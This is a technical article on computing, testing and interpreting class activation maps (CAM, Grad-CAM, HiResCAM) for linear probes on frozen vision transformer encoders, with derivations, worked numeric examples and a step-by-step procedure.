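# Class activation maps for linear probes on frozen vision transformers: how to compute them, test them and read them

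## Frozen encoders, linear probes and class activation maps

A class activation map is a heatmap over an image that shows which regions contributed to a classifier's score for one class. Researchers developed it in the mid-2010s for convolutional neural networks and now draw similar maps for vision transformers, a newer kind of image model. Often the classifier is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the output vectors of a large pretrained image encoder whose weights are kept fixed ("frozen"). The heatmap then reflects both the encoder and the probe, which were trained separately, and how much it can reveal about either depends on how a vision transformer stores information about an image.

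### How a vision transformer represents an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer by taking an architecture from language processing and changing as little of it as possible. The model cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch like a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives a grid of 14 by 14, which makes 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed length $D$ (768 in the Base model, 1,024 in the Large one), and the model adds a learned position embedding, a vector that differs from one grid position to the next. The result is a patch token. The model also puts a class token at the front of the sequence. It starts from the same learned vector for every image and corresponds to no part of the picture.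 So 197 vectors enter the first layer and 197 leave the last. (Some encoders add a few more vectors without a position, register tokens, to give global information a place of its own.)

Self-attention is the step that moves information between positions. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all shorter vectors of length $D_h$. It takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with the key of every token $j$, divides by $\sqrt{D_h}$, and applies a softmax, which gives weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$. The output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is token $j$'s value. The sum covers all tokens, not only the neighbours of $i$. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, and a further linear map combines their outputs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the weights reached. In the lowest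 layers, some heads already spread over most of the image while others stayed local, and the typical distance grew with depth.

The model adds the output of each step to the token vector and keeps what was there before:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here MSA is multi-head self-attention, and $\ell$ is the layer number. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a 12-layer model, a token's final vector is its starting vector plus 24 added vectors, and this sum makes it possible to split a score by layer.

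The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a two-layer network with a nonlinearity between its layers. In the Base model, it expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, then reduces it back to 768. It applies the same weights to each token separately, so it can compute new features from the information already in a token but can't move information between tokens.

Layer normalisation (LN) takes each token separately, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. The model does this before every attention and MLP step, and once more at the end. Because the divisor depends on the token, doubling one component of a token does not double that component after normalisation. Anyone who splits a probe's score into parts therefore has to say whether the split happens before or after the final layer norm.

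After twelve such layers, the token in row 3, column 5 still occupies that place in the grid, but its contents may have come from any part of the image. This causes most of the difficulty in reading these heatmaps.

### Linear probes on frozen encoders

People freeze encoders because several good general-purpose ones already exist. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer on 142 million unlabelled images, aiming for features that work without fine-tuning (further training of the encoder). One part of their training objective compares class tokens from different crops of the same image, and another compares patch tokens at masked positions, so pretraining shapes both kinds of token. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to 7 billion parameters. CLIP, the other common choice, learns from pairs of images and captions. Oquab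 and colleagues object to this kind of supervision because a caption only approximates what an image contains. Groups in histopathology and medical imaging have trained their own self-supervised encoders, since images in those fields often lack usable descriptions.

Freezing the encoder also saves compute. Siméoni and colleagues point out that one pass through the network can serve many tasks, and its outputs can be cached. *CanViT* (2026) describes this workflow for the five smaller DINOv3 transformers, which Meta had released without an ImageNet classifier. Each encoder runs once on 512-pixel images (1,024 patch tokens each), and the probes are trained only on the stored class tokens. Computing a heatmap afterwards requires running the encoder again, because the cache contains no patch tokens.

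The probe itself is one line of algebra. If $h$ is the vector that the probe receives, the logit (raw score) for class $c$ is

$$s_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$$

with a learned weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$. The readout determines what $h$ is: the class token, the average of the patch tokens, both joined together, or a learned weighted average known as attention pooling. Not every classifier on a frozen encoder has this form. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports experiments with frozen DINOv3 features and a head of about 2.1 million parameters that contains two normalisation layers and a nonlinearity. Papers may describe such a set-up as "frozen-feature probing" too, but the algebra of a linear probe does not apply to it.

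A probe's accuracy measures linear separability, meaning how well flat boundaries in the feature space divide the classes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced the method, compares probes to thermometers because they take a reading at a layer without influencing the model. Linear separability can increase with depth even though no layer can contain more information about an image than the pixels do. In the paper's experiments on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, probe error fell from 99% on the input to 31% after the last block. The deeper layers had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

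High accuracy also does not show which evidence a probe relies on. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear probes on the class tokens of many encoders. On the ImageNet validation set, DINOv2 reached 87.3%, DINOv3 88.4%, and two encoders trained with text supervision, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, 89.1% and 89.3%. On ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs, accuracy for the same four ranged from 66.4% to 80.2%. Accuracies within two points of each other on one test set are therefore poor evidence that probes respond to the same things in an image, which is a reason to want a picture of where the score comes from.

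### From CAM to Grad-CAM

The original picture of this sort came from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They worked with convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over the image, layer after layer. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, one per channel. Write $f_k(p)$ for the value of channel $k$ at grid position $p$, and $w_{c,k}$ for the weight that class $c$ gives to channel $k$. In their networks, global average pooling reduces each grid to a single number, and a linear layer turns these numbers into class scores. Without the bias, and with the pooling written as a sum (dividing by the number of positions changes only the scale), the score is

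$$S_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} \Big(\sum_p f_k(p)\Big) = \sum_p \Big(\sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k(p)\Big)$$

Zhou and colleagues swapped the two sums and named the inner one the class activation map (CAM):

$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k(p)$$

Each position gets a number, and the numbers add up to the score. Enlarging this grid of numbers to the size of the image gives the heatmap.

To test the maps, they drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum. In the ImageNet localisation challenge, a refined version of this procedure had a top-5 error of 37.1%, against 34.2% for AlexNet, a network whose training included human-drawn boxes. In an experiment more relevant to probes, they kept the trained network's pooled features, fitted a linear support vector machine (a kind of linear classifier) to new datasets, and used its weights to draw maps, which are therefore class activation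 maps for a linear probe. A box matched the human-drawn one if their overlap was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. On photographs of 200 bird species, the boxes matched in 41.0% of images, against 5.5% expected by chance.

CAM needs average pooling followed directly by a linear layer, and many networks end differently. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by using gradients in place of the classifier's weights. For a class score $y^c$ and channel grids $A^k$ with $Z$ positions each,

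$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map keeps only evidence in favour of the class. In a network with average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient at every position is the class weight divided by $Z$, so Grad-CAM returns the positive part of the CAM up to a constant factor. In any other network, $\alpha_k^c$ is a linear approximation, and the map may not add up to the score.

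Both formulas can turn any grid of vectors into a grid of numbers. The structure of the convolutional network justified placing that grid over the image. A unit at position $p$ depends only on a window of pixels around that position, its receptive field, and Zhou and colleagues expected each channel to respond to some visual pattern inside the window. Grad-CAM also assumes that one weight per channel is enough for the whole image, so that a pattern counts equally wherever it appears. This is true with average pooling but not necessarily with other classifier heads.

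A vision transformer still has a spatial grid, but much of the justification for class activation maps is lost because its attention layers are global from the start and its channels need not correspond to separate visual patterns. If a probe averages the patch tokens, swapping the sums still works exactly. If it takes the class token, its input has no spatial position, and Grad-CAM needs one of many possible adaptations. Authors seldom explain which one they chose or why. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 either justified the transfer or cited earlier work that had made it explicitly.

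### Four claims that people rest on one heatmap

Take a probe that scores photographs for "boat", and a heatmap that is bright over a hull. Someone who shows this map may have any of these claims in mind:

- The score arises at these token positions. The patch tokens at the hull contribute most of the boat logit. This is a claim about arithmetic at the encoder's output, and for some readouts one can check it exactly.
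- These pixels caused it. Changing the hull's pixels would change the logit more than changing pixels elsewhere. Attention may have brought information into the hull's tokens from other parts of the image, so this claim needs either experiments on the image or a way to trace the score back through the encoder.
- The probe reads this feature. Its weights respond to the shape of the hull, say, and not to the paint or the waterline. A heatmap marks a place, and many features share a place.
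- The encoder represents or uses this feature. Here the claim has moved from the probe to the network beneath it.

In an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps suggested where to look for the feature a network was using, but most of the evidence for that feature came from the data and from retraining. They trained the network to tell doctors from nurses with pictures from an image search engine, and it did worse on test images (82%) than its validation accuracy had suggested. The maps were bright over faces and hair, which alone would also be compatible with a network that responds to glasses or surgical caps. They concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men, 93% of the nurses were women, and the errors fell on female doctors and male nurses. When they rebalanced the training set and retrained the network,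 accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%.

Claims that an encoder represents a feature and that it uses the feature need separate evidence. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) generated street scenes that were identical except for one thing, such as the presence of a pedestrian. They then trained linear probes on the internal activations of small models that answer questions about images. In some cases the probe could tell the scenes apart but the model still answered the question wrongly, so the information was linearly available and the model failed to use it correctly. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read a feature from the activations, but it doesn't show that any of the encoder's own computation depends on that feature. A heatmap drawn from the probe's weights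 has the same limit.

### Faithfulness and localisation

Researchers judge heatmaps by faithfulness and localisation, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the map matches what changes the model's output, while localisation is how well it matches a box or mask that a person has drawn around the object.

Selvaraju and colleagues measured both localisation and faithfulness. To test localisation, they compared boxes derived from the maps with human-drawn boxes on ImageNet. Grad-CAM had a top-1 error of 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM. To test faithfulness, they masked patches of each image, recorded how much the score changed, and correlated the changes with the map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, both weak. Masking may explain some of the weakness, since masked images look unlike anything in the training data. Even so, these results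 are little reason to assume that a map which locates objects fairly well also ranks regions by their effect on the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability of practically zero. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They took this as evidence of robustness, and the map may well reflect the cat logit accurately. But it localises an animal to which the network assigns almost no probability, so good localisation isn't evidence that the network's prediction depends on the object.

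An invented boat classifier shows how a map can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose that nearly every boat in the probe's training set was on water, and that the boat logit for a photograph of a dinghy on a lake is 6. Painting over the dinghy with more water lowers the logit to 5.5, while keeping the dinghy and replacing the lake with tarmac lowers it to 1. The logit depends mostly on the lake, so a map that is bright there is faithful, even though it scores badly against a box around the dinghy. A map that is bright over the dinghy would get an excellent localisation score but misdescribe the classifier. Testing the probe on more photographs of boats on water would not expose its reliance on water, because it would still classify them correctly, but a photograph of a boat on a trailer might.

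In a vision transformer, attention may also have carried information about the surrounding water into the dinghy's patch tokens, where the probe picks it up. A map of token contributions then peaks on the dinghy. It correctly shows which token positions contribute, but the pixels that matter are still those of the lake. Replacing the water would reveal this problem, but comparing the map with a human-drawn box would not.

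## Computing the map when the probe reads averaged patch tokens

A probe that averages the patch tokens before scoring them has an exact map, because both of its steps are linear. Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the final patch tokens of one image. For a class with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the logit is

$$s = w^\top \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\Big) + b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{w^\top z_i}{N} + b$$

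Token $i$ contributes $w^\top z_i / N$, and the contributions plus the bias add up exactly to the logit. Zhou and colleagues swapped the order of summation in the same way for convolutional networks.

Averaging the patch tokens is a common readout. *RePack then Refine* (2025) uses it for its ImageNet probe on frozen features, and *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline alongside a probe on the encoder's summary token. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that the CAM formula applies directly, without retraining, to vision transformers that average their patch tokens. The paper describes these tokens as preserving their correspondence to image regions. The formula holds even if they don't, but reading the map as a picture of the image requires that correspondence. The paper's example maps come from Swin, a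 transformer that computes attention within small windows, which makes the assumption safer than in a standard vision transformer.

Averaging the patch tokens can lower accuracy a lot. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026), probes on DINOv2 features reached 89.49% on the bird dataset CUB when they read the class token and 68.55% when they read averaged patches. For BEiT, another pretrained transformer, the averaged patches did better than the class token, and for a transformer trained with labels the two were similar. If you deploy a class-token probe on DINOv2 and train a second probe on averaged patches just to draw the maps, the maps explain the second probe, which is wrong about three times as often on CUB.

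### Why CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree here

Differentiating the logit with respect to any one token gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_i} = \frac{w}{N}$$

The gradient is the same at every position, as in a convolutional network with average pooling, so Grad-CAM's value before the ReLU is the CAM value $w^\top z_i$ divided by $N$.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over positions. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and the activation at each position and sums over channels. They proved that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps, up to a constant factor, for a convolutional network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. The proof uses only those last two steps, so it also applies to patch tokens.

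Grad-CAM and HiResCAM no longer agree once the classifier weights positions differently. Suppose a classifier applies the weights $w/4$ to the tokens at three positions and $-w/4$ to the token at a fourth, then sums the results. Suppose also that the products $w^\top z_i$ are 1, −1 and −2 at the first three positions and 4 at the fourth. The fourth token's true contribution is −1, the most negative of the four. Grad-CAM averages the weights to $w/8$ and gives that token 0.5, the highest value in the map, while HiResCAM gives it the correct value of −1.

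Draelos and Carin measured this divergence on two convolutional networks that end in a single linear layer without pooling. HiResCAM is exact for such networks, so its distance from the true contributions was zero. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. Grad-CAM still overlapped slightly more with human-drawn object masks than HiResCAM did (31.8% against 29.1% on one network, 29.4% against 28.9% on the other). Draelos and Carin suspected that averaging the gradients spreads the map beyond the regions the network used, so that it covers more of the object.

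HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to more complicated heads. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a breast MRI classifier that passes DINOv3 features through a further transformer. Patches were removed in order of their map value and the model's confidence was recorded, so a lower average confidence meant a better map. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, HiResCAM 0.417 and a random order 0.512. The classifier was only 57% accurate and the test set had 116 samples, so this is weak evidence for preferring Grad-CAM generally. It does show that the choice between the two methods matters outside the averaged readout, where they no longer give the same map.

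The derivation also assumes that one differentiates the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues specified the score before the softmax for Grad-CAM, and code that differentiates the probability $p_c$ instead computes

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_i} = \frac{p_c}{N}\Big(w_c - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)$$

This brings in the weights of all the other classes and shrinks towards zero as the probe becomes certain. The resulting map can be useful, but it does not decompose the logit.

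### Four tokens, and what ReLU and scaling do to them

Take an image with only four patch tokens, each with two features, and a class with $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $b = 0.5$.

| Token | Product $w^\top z_i$ | Contribution $w^\top z_i/4$ | Product after ReLU | ReLU, then min-max | Min-max without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
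| (0, 2) | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean of the products is 0.5, and adding the bias gives a logit of 1.0. After the ReLU, the map shows 4, 1, 0 and 0, whose mean is 1.25. Adding the bias to that mean gives 1.75, which is 0.75 too high because the ReLU replaced the two negative products with zeros. Readers can't see this evidence against the class in the map, because the two tokens that count against the class look the same as tokens that contribute nothing.

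Selvaraju and colleagues argued for the ReLU on the grounds that negative values probably belong to other categories in the image. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and localised it less well. The ReLU is sensible for drawing a box around an object, but it discards the negative values, which are also needed to explain where a score comes from.

Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range, so every map runs from 0 to 1 and its original magnitude is lost. Wall and colleagues describe it as the usual last step before the overlay. If every token in the example were a tenth as long, the products would be 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, and the logit would be 0.55, nearly all of it from the bias. The scaled map would still be identical.

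Without the ReLU, the scaling also removes the sign. If an image's products are −1, −4, −6 and −7, every token lowers the logit, which is −4. A sigmoid turns that into a probability of about 2%, compared with 73% for the original example, but the scaled values are again 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0. (With the ReLU first, this image gives a map of zeros, and the scaling has to divide zero by zero.) A bright region in a min-max map therefore means only that the region ranks above the rest of the same image. It is not evidence that the probe found the class there, and brightness cannot be compared between maps of different images or classes.

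A better display keeps the signed contributions, uses a colour scale with a neutral colour at zero, and applies the same limits to every image in a figure. It also helps to print the totals beside each map, which in the example are +1.25 from two tokens, −0.75 from the other two and +0.5 from the bias.

### Where normalisation sits

Most vision transformers apply a final layer normalisation, and the map depends on whether it comes before or after the average.

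If it comes before, it does no harm. Layer normalisation treats each token separately, so one can define $z_i$ as the normalised token, and the decomposition is exact as it stands. The DINOv2 classifier code, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, averages patch tokens that the encoder has already normalised. However, it also joins the class token to that average, so the logit has two parts:

$$s = w_{\text{cls}}^\top z_{\text{cls}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_{\text{patch}}^\top z_i + b$$

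The patch map accounts for only the second term. In the variant of this code that reads four layers, the input is four class tokens and one patch average, so four fifths of the probe's weights are not used in the patch map. Their contribution to the score varies from image to image, so one should report $w_{\text{cls}}^\top z_{\text{cls}}$ along with the map.

If normalisation comes after the average, the probe's score is no longer linear in the tokens. The classifier code that Meta released with its masked autoencoder, a transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches, has an option of this kind. Write $x_i$ for the unnormalised tokens and $\bar{x}$ for their average. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $\bar{x}$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the layer's learned scale and offset, the logit is

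$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{(w \odot \gamma)^\top (x_i - \mu \mathbf{1})}{\sigma} + w^\top \beta + b$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The terms still add up to the logit if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are held at their values for this image. But both depend on all the tokens, so changing one token changes the contribution of every other, and the formula can no longer be used to predict the effect of the change. Token length also matters more here. A token ten times as long as its neighbours, pointing the same way, has ten times the influence of each on the average, whereas normalising first would even out their influence.

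When automatic differentiation runs through the normalisation, the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU add up to zero however high the logit is. This is because multiplying $\bar{x}$ by a positive constant leaves the normalised vector unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. The logit therefore doesn't change along the direction of $\bar{x}$, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The map may still look ordinary. Recovering the decomposition above requires treating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as constants when taking the gradient, then adding the constant terms back. The same problem affects probes that rescale the pooled vector to unit length.

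### Standardised features and the bias

Many probes standardise their input: for each feature, they subtract its mean over the training images and divide by its standard deviation. Unlike layer normalisation, this uses the same numbers for every image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), a batch normalisation layer without learned parameters does this job in front of the linear probe, and the paper points out that the classifier can absorb the layer after training. If the probe has weights $v$ and bias $a$ on standardised features with means $m_k$ and standard deviations $\tau_k$, the equivalent probe on the raw features has

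$$w_k = \frac{v_k}{\tau_k}, \qquad b = a - \sum_k \frac{v_k m_k}{\tau_k}$$

The four-token example could have come from such a probe, with means (2, 0), standard deviations (2, 0.5), $v = (2, -0.25)$ and $a = 2.5$. Folding the means and standard deviations into the probe's parameters gives back $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $b = 0.5$. A common mistake is to apply the trained probe's $v$ and $a$ directly to raw tokens. Here the products would become 8, 3.5, −0.5 and −4, giving a logit of 4.25 instead of 1.0.

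One can also apply the standardisation to each token instead of folding it into the probe. This is equally exact. The products become 2, −1, −3 and −4 and the bias becomes 2.5, so the logit is still 1.0. The differences between tokens are unchanged, but the token (2, 2) is now evidence against the class instead of for it. This is because the folded version measures each token against a vector of zeros, while the unfolded version measures it against the average training feature. Both are valid, since the data do not determine where zero lies, so a claim that a region "counts against" a class has meaning only if the author names the baseline. Softmax probes have a further ambiguity, because probes that give identical probabilities can have different maps.

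The bias raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since it belongs to no position. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero after finding that it made almost no difference to accuracy. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, spread the internal bias terms of their model evenly over the patches, so that the map alone adds up to the logit. Spreading the bias this way in the example turns the products into 4.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The differences between tokens stay the same, but a slightly negative product can rise above zero, and its token then shows up in the map after the ReLU. It seems cleaner to leave the bias out of the map and state its value. The offset $\beta$ of a final layer norm similarly adds the same amount, $w^\top\beta/N$, to every token of every image.

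### From 196 numbers to a picture

The map's 196 values must be enlarged to cover the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Nearest-neighbour enlargement fills a block of 16 by 16 pixels with each value, so the grid stays visible. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring values, which gives the smooth blobs familiar from published heatmaps but also produces values that no token has. The result depends on whether the ReLU is applied before or after interpolation. Halfway between tokens with values of 4 and −2, the map shows 2 if the ReLU comes first and 1 if interpolation does.

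So a smooth edge that seems to follow the outline of a boat is partly an artefact of interpolation, and the map does not support claims about detail finer than one patch. A larger input image gives a finer grid, but it also produces different tokens and usually a different logit, so the finer map is not a sharper version of the coarse one.

### The procedure

1. Switch the encoder and the probe to evaluation mode, and prepare the image exactly as for the probe's training. Run both and keep the logit $s$ that the probe returns.
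2. Take the patch tokens at the point where the probe averages them, which usually means after the final layer norm. Leave out the class token and any register tokens, unless the probe includes them in its average. In that case, count them in $N$ and report their contributions separately.
3. Fold any standardisation into $w$ and $b$.
4. Compute $w^\top z_i / N$ for every token and keep the signs.
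5. Check that the contributions plus $b$ equal $s$ up to rounding error. For a joined readout, add the class-token term first.
6. Arrange the values in the grid, row by row.
7. Enlarge the grid and colour it with zero at a fixed colour. State the logit, the bias and the colour limits in the caption.

The sum check in step 5 takes one line of code. It fails if the tokens come from the wrong layer, if a register token is included among the patches, if the weights belong to another class, or if someone forgot to fold the standardisation. It can't detect a scrambled grid, because a sum does not depend on order. To test the grid order, one can pass the numbers 0 to 195 through the same reshaping code and check whether the top row is 0 to 13.

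Standard tools need care at steps 2 and 6. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, part of the documentation of a widely used Grad-CAM library, gives code for a model with 145 tokens. The code drops the first token and reshapes the other 144 to 12 by 12. If an encoder has four register tokens, dropping only the first token leaves four vectors too many. An older guide to the same library, *PyTorch library for CAM methods* (Gildenblat, 2021), recommends taking the tokens just before the last attention step. That advice is meant for classifiers that read the class token, for which the gradient at the final patch tokens is zero. With an averaged readout, following it makes the map inexact and has no benefit, because the gradient must then pass through the last attention step and the last MLP, and the products no longer add up to the logit. Of the 175 papers that Wall and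 colleagues audited, 17 cited only this library for their method.

### What the exact map establishes

A map that passes the sum check shows where the score arises in the final token grid. It also gives the effect of one intervention, since replacing token $i$ with a vector of zeros just before the average lowers the logit by exactly $w^\top z_i / N$. In the example, zeroing the token (4, 0) lowers the logit from 1.0 to 0.

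Dropping the token and averaging over the remaining three is a different intervention, and takes the logit to −0.17. It lowers the logit only if the token's product is above the mean of all the products. A token whose product is positive but below that mean counts as evidence for the class in the map, but dropping it raises the logit. In a grid of 196 tokens, the two interventions differ little for any single token, but they can still change the logit in opposite directions.

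Both interventions take place after the encoder has finished. Painting over a patch of the image changes the encoder's input, and because attention mixes the patches, every token may change. Jeanneret and colleagues changed the architecture to prevent this mixing. In their Hindered Transformer, patch tokens never exchange information, and only the class token collects from them. Each vector in the final sum therefore has its content from a single patch, although the attention weight on it still depends on the others. A frozen encoder with ordinary self-attention has no such restriction, so even an exact map does not by itself show which pixels the score depends on.

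## Computing a map when the probe reads the class token

A probe on the class token computes $s = w^\top z_{\text{cls}} + b$. No patch token appears in this formula, so there is no sum over positions to rearrange into a map. The class token receives information from the patch tokens inside the encoder, so the map has to be traced back at least to the last layer where this happens.

### Why the last-layer map is blank

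Applying Grad-CAM to the encoder's final output, as one would with a convolutional network, produces a map that is zero everywhere. The score does not depend on the 196 final patch tokens, so the logit's gradient with respect to each of them is exactly zero. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get its channel weights, so the weights are zero too. Wall and colleagues show nearly blank last-layer maps for a standard ViT-B/16 (the Base model with 16-pixel patches).

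Moving back a little within the last block may not help. After the block's attention step, the MLP and layer norms process each token separately, and only the class token reaches the probe, so the gradient at patch positions is zero everywhere after that step. The patches last affect the score as keys and values in the attention step, and the encoder computes those from the output of the block's first layer norm. MMPretrain's *cam visualization*, a guide to an image-classification toolbox, warns against using the last block's output for this reason and gives the first layer norm of the twelfth block as its example for a vision transformer. According to Wall and colleagues, the pytorch-grad-cam library and many papers also use the output of a first layer norm.

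Freezing the encoder can cause a separate failure that is easy to confuse with this one. *Can't get Grad-CAM working on Sequential (backbone, clf) model*, a PyTorch forum thread, traces the trouble partly to a frozen backbone, for which the software had recorded no gradients. The weights can stay frozen as long as the input image is marked as requiring gradients and gradient recording stays on during the encoder's pass.

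A more dangerous mistake, because the map looks normal, is to take Grad-CAM's channel weights from the gradient at the class token and apply them to the patch tokens. Wall and colleagues list this variant. At the final layer that gradient is $w$, so the map shows $w^\top z_i$. This is the formula for a probe on averaged patch tokens, but here the probe learned $w$ for the class token. Replacing the final-layer patch tokens with random numbers would change the map completely and leave the logit unchanged. The map measures how far each patch token points along $w$, but patch tokens and the class token need not represent the same information in the same directions. Cheng et al. (2025) point out that in a transformer trained to classify from its class token, the other last-layer tokens are not trained. DINOv2 trains both kinds, but with separate parts of its objective.

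### Splitting the last attention step

The most direct remedy is to write out what the last block adds to the class token. Let $z_0$ be the class token as it enters the block, and let $x_0, \dots, x_N$ be all the tokens after the block's first layer norm, with the class token at index 0. Head $h$ gives token $i$ the attention weight $\alpha_i^h$, and the matrix $W^h$ combines that head's value map with its part of the output map. The class token leaves the block as

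$$y = z_0 + \sum_h \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^h\, W^h x_i + m$$

where $m$ is the output of the MLP, together with the constant biases of the attention step. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this split to study CLIP.

A final layer norm usually stands between $y$ and the probe. As with a norm after averaging, one can hold its mean and standard deviation at their values for the image, which turns it into a fixed linear map. If $g = w \odot \gamma$ and $\bar g$ is the mean of its entries, the effective weights are $u = (g - \bar g \mathbf{1})/\sigma$. Token $i$ then contributes

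$$c_i = \sum_h \alpha_i^h\, u^\top W^h x_i$$

and the logit is

$$s = u^\top z_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_i + u^\top m + w^\top \beta + b$$

This sum is exact, so the sum check for averaged patches works here too. DINOv2 multiplies the output of each attention step by a learned scale per channel, so $W^h$ must include that scale. Fast attention code often doesn't return the weights $\alpha_i^h$, which then have to be recomputed from the queries and keys.

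A small example with one head and three patches shows how the map differs from a plot of the attention. The class token gives attention 0.1 to itself and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to the patches. If a token received all the attention, it would add $u^\top W x_i$ to the logit. This amount, written "$w$·value", is 0.1, 3 and −1 for the three patches.

| Token | Attention | $w$·value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
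| Patch 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Patch 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 |

Patch 1 receives three times as much attention as patch 2 but contributes a tenth as much. An attention map would be brightest over patch 1, and it would be the same for every class because attention does not depend on the probe.

The patches' contributions add up to 0.56. If the logit is 2.0, their direct share is 28%. The other 1.44 comes from the class token's input to the block ($u^\top z_0$), its attention to itself, the MLP's output and the biases. For example, if the class token's own $w$·value is 0.4, its attention to itself contributes 0.04 and the remaining terms contribute 1.40. Percentages can mislead when the terms have different signs. If the remainder were −0.30, the logit would be 0.26 and the patches' share 215%, so it is safer to print the amounts as well.

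Each contribution describes what happens if only that patch's value changes. Setting the value of patch 2 to zero lowers the logit by 0.6 if the attention weights, the MLP's output and the scale of the final norm stay fixed. Changing the image itself would change all three. Even within the attention step, zeroing a patch's value and blocking attention to it have different effects. If the class token can no longer attend to patch 1, the softmax spreads that attention over the other tokens, whose weights rise to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The attention step's total then rises from 0.60 to 1.35, and the logit from 2.0 to 2.75 with the other terms held fixed. Blocking patch 1 raises the score even though its contribution is small and positive, because more of the attention then goes to patch 2.

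### How much the last step leaves out

Part of the missing 1.44 also comes from patches, because $z_0$ includes what the class token gathered from them through attention in every earlier block. If we expand the sum further, the final class token equals its starting vector plus the output of every attention step and every MLP. Each attention output splits by patch as before, and adding a patch position's contributions over layers and heads gives a fuller map. This map still counts only what each layer adds directly to the class token. Accounting for how one layer's output changes the next layer's computation requires attribution through all layers.

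Gandelsman and colleagues measured which of these terms matter for CLIP, whose zero-shot classifier works much like a linear probe but uses the vector for a phrase such as "An image of a dog" in place of learned weights. The researchers replaced the direct contributions of chosen layers with their averages over the ImageNet validation set, which made them the same for every image. Averaging the contributions of all MLPs lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% for ViT-B/16 and from 75.3% to 74.1% for the larger ViT-L/14. Averaging those of every attention layer except the last four made little difference, but including the last four caused a large drop. Averaging what the class token drew from itself lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

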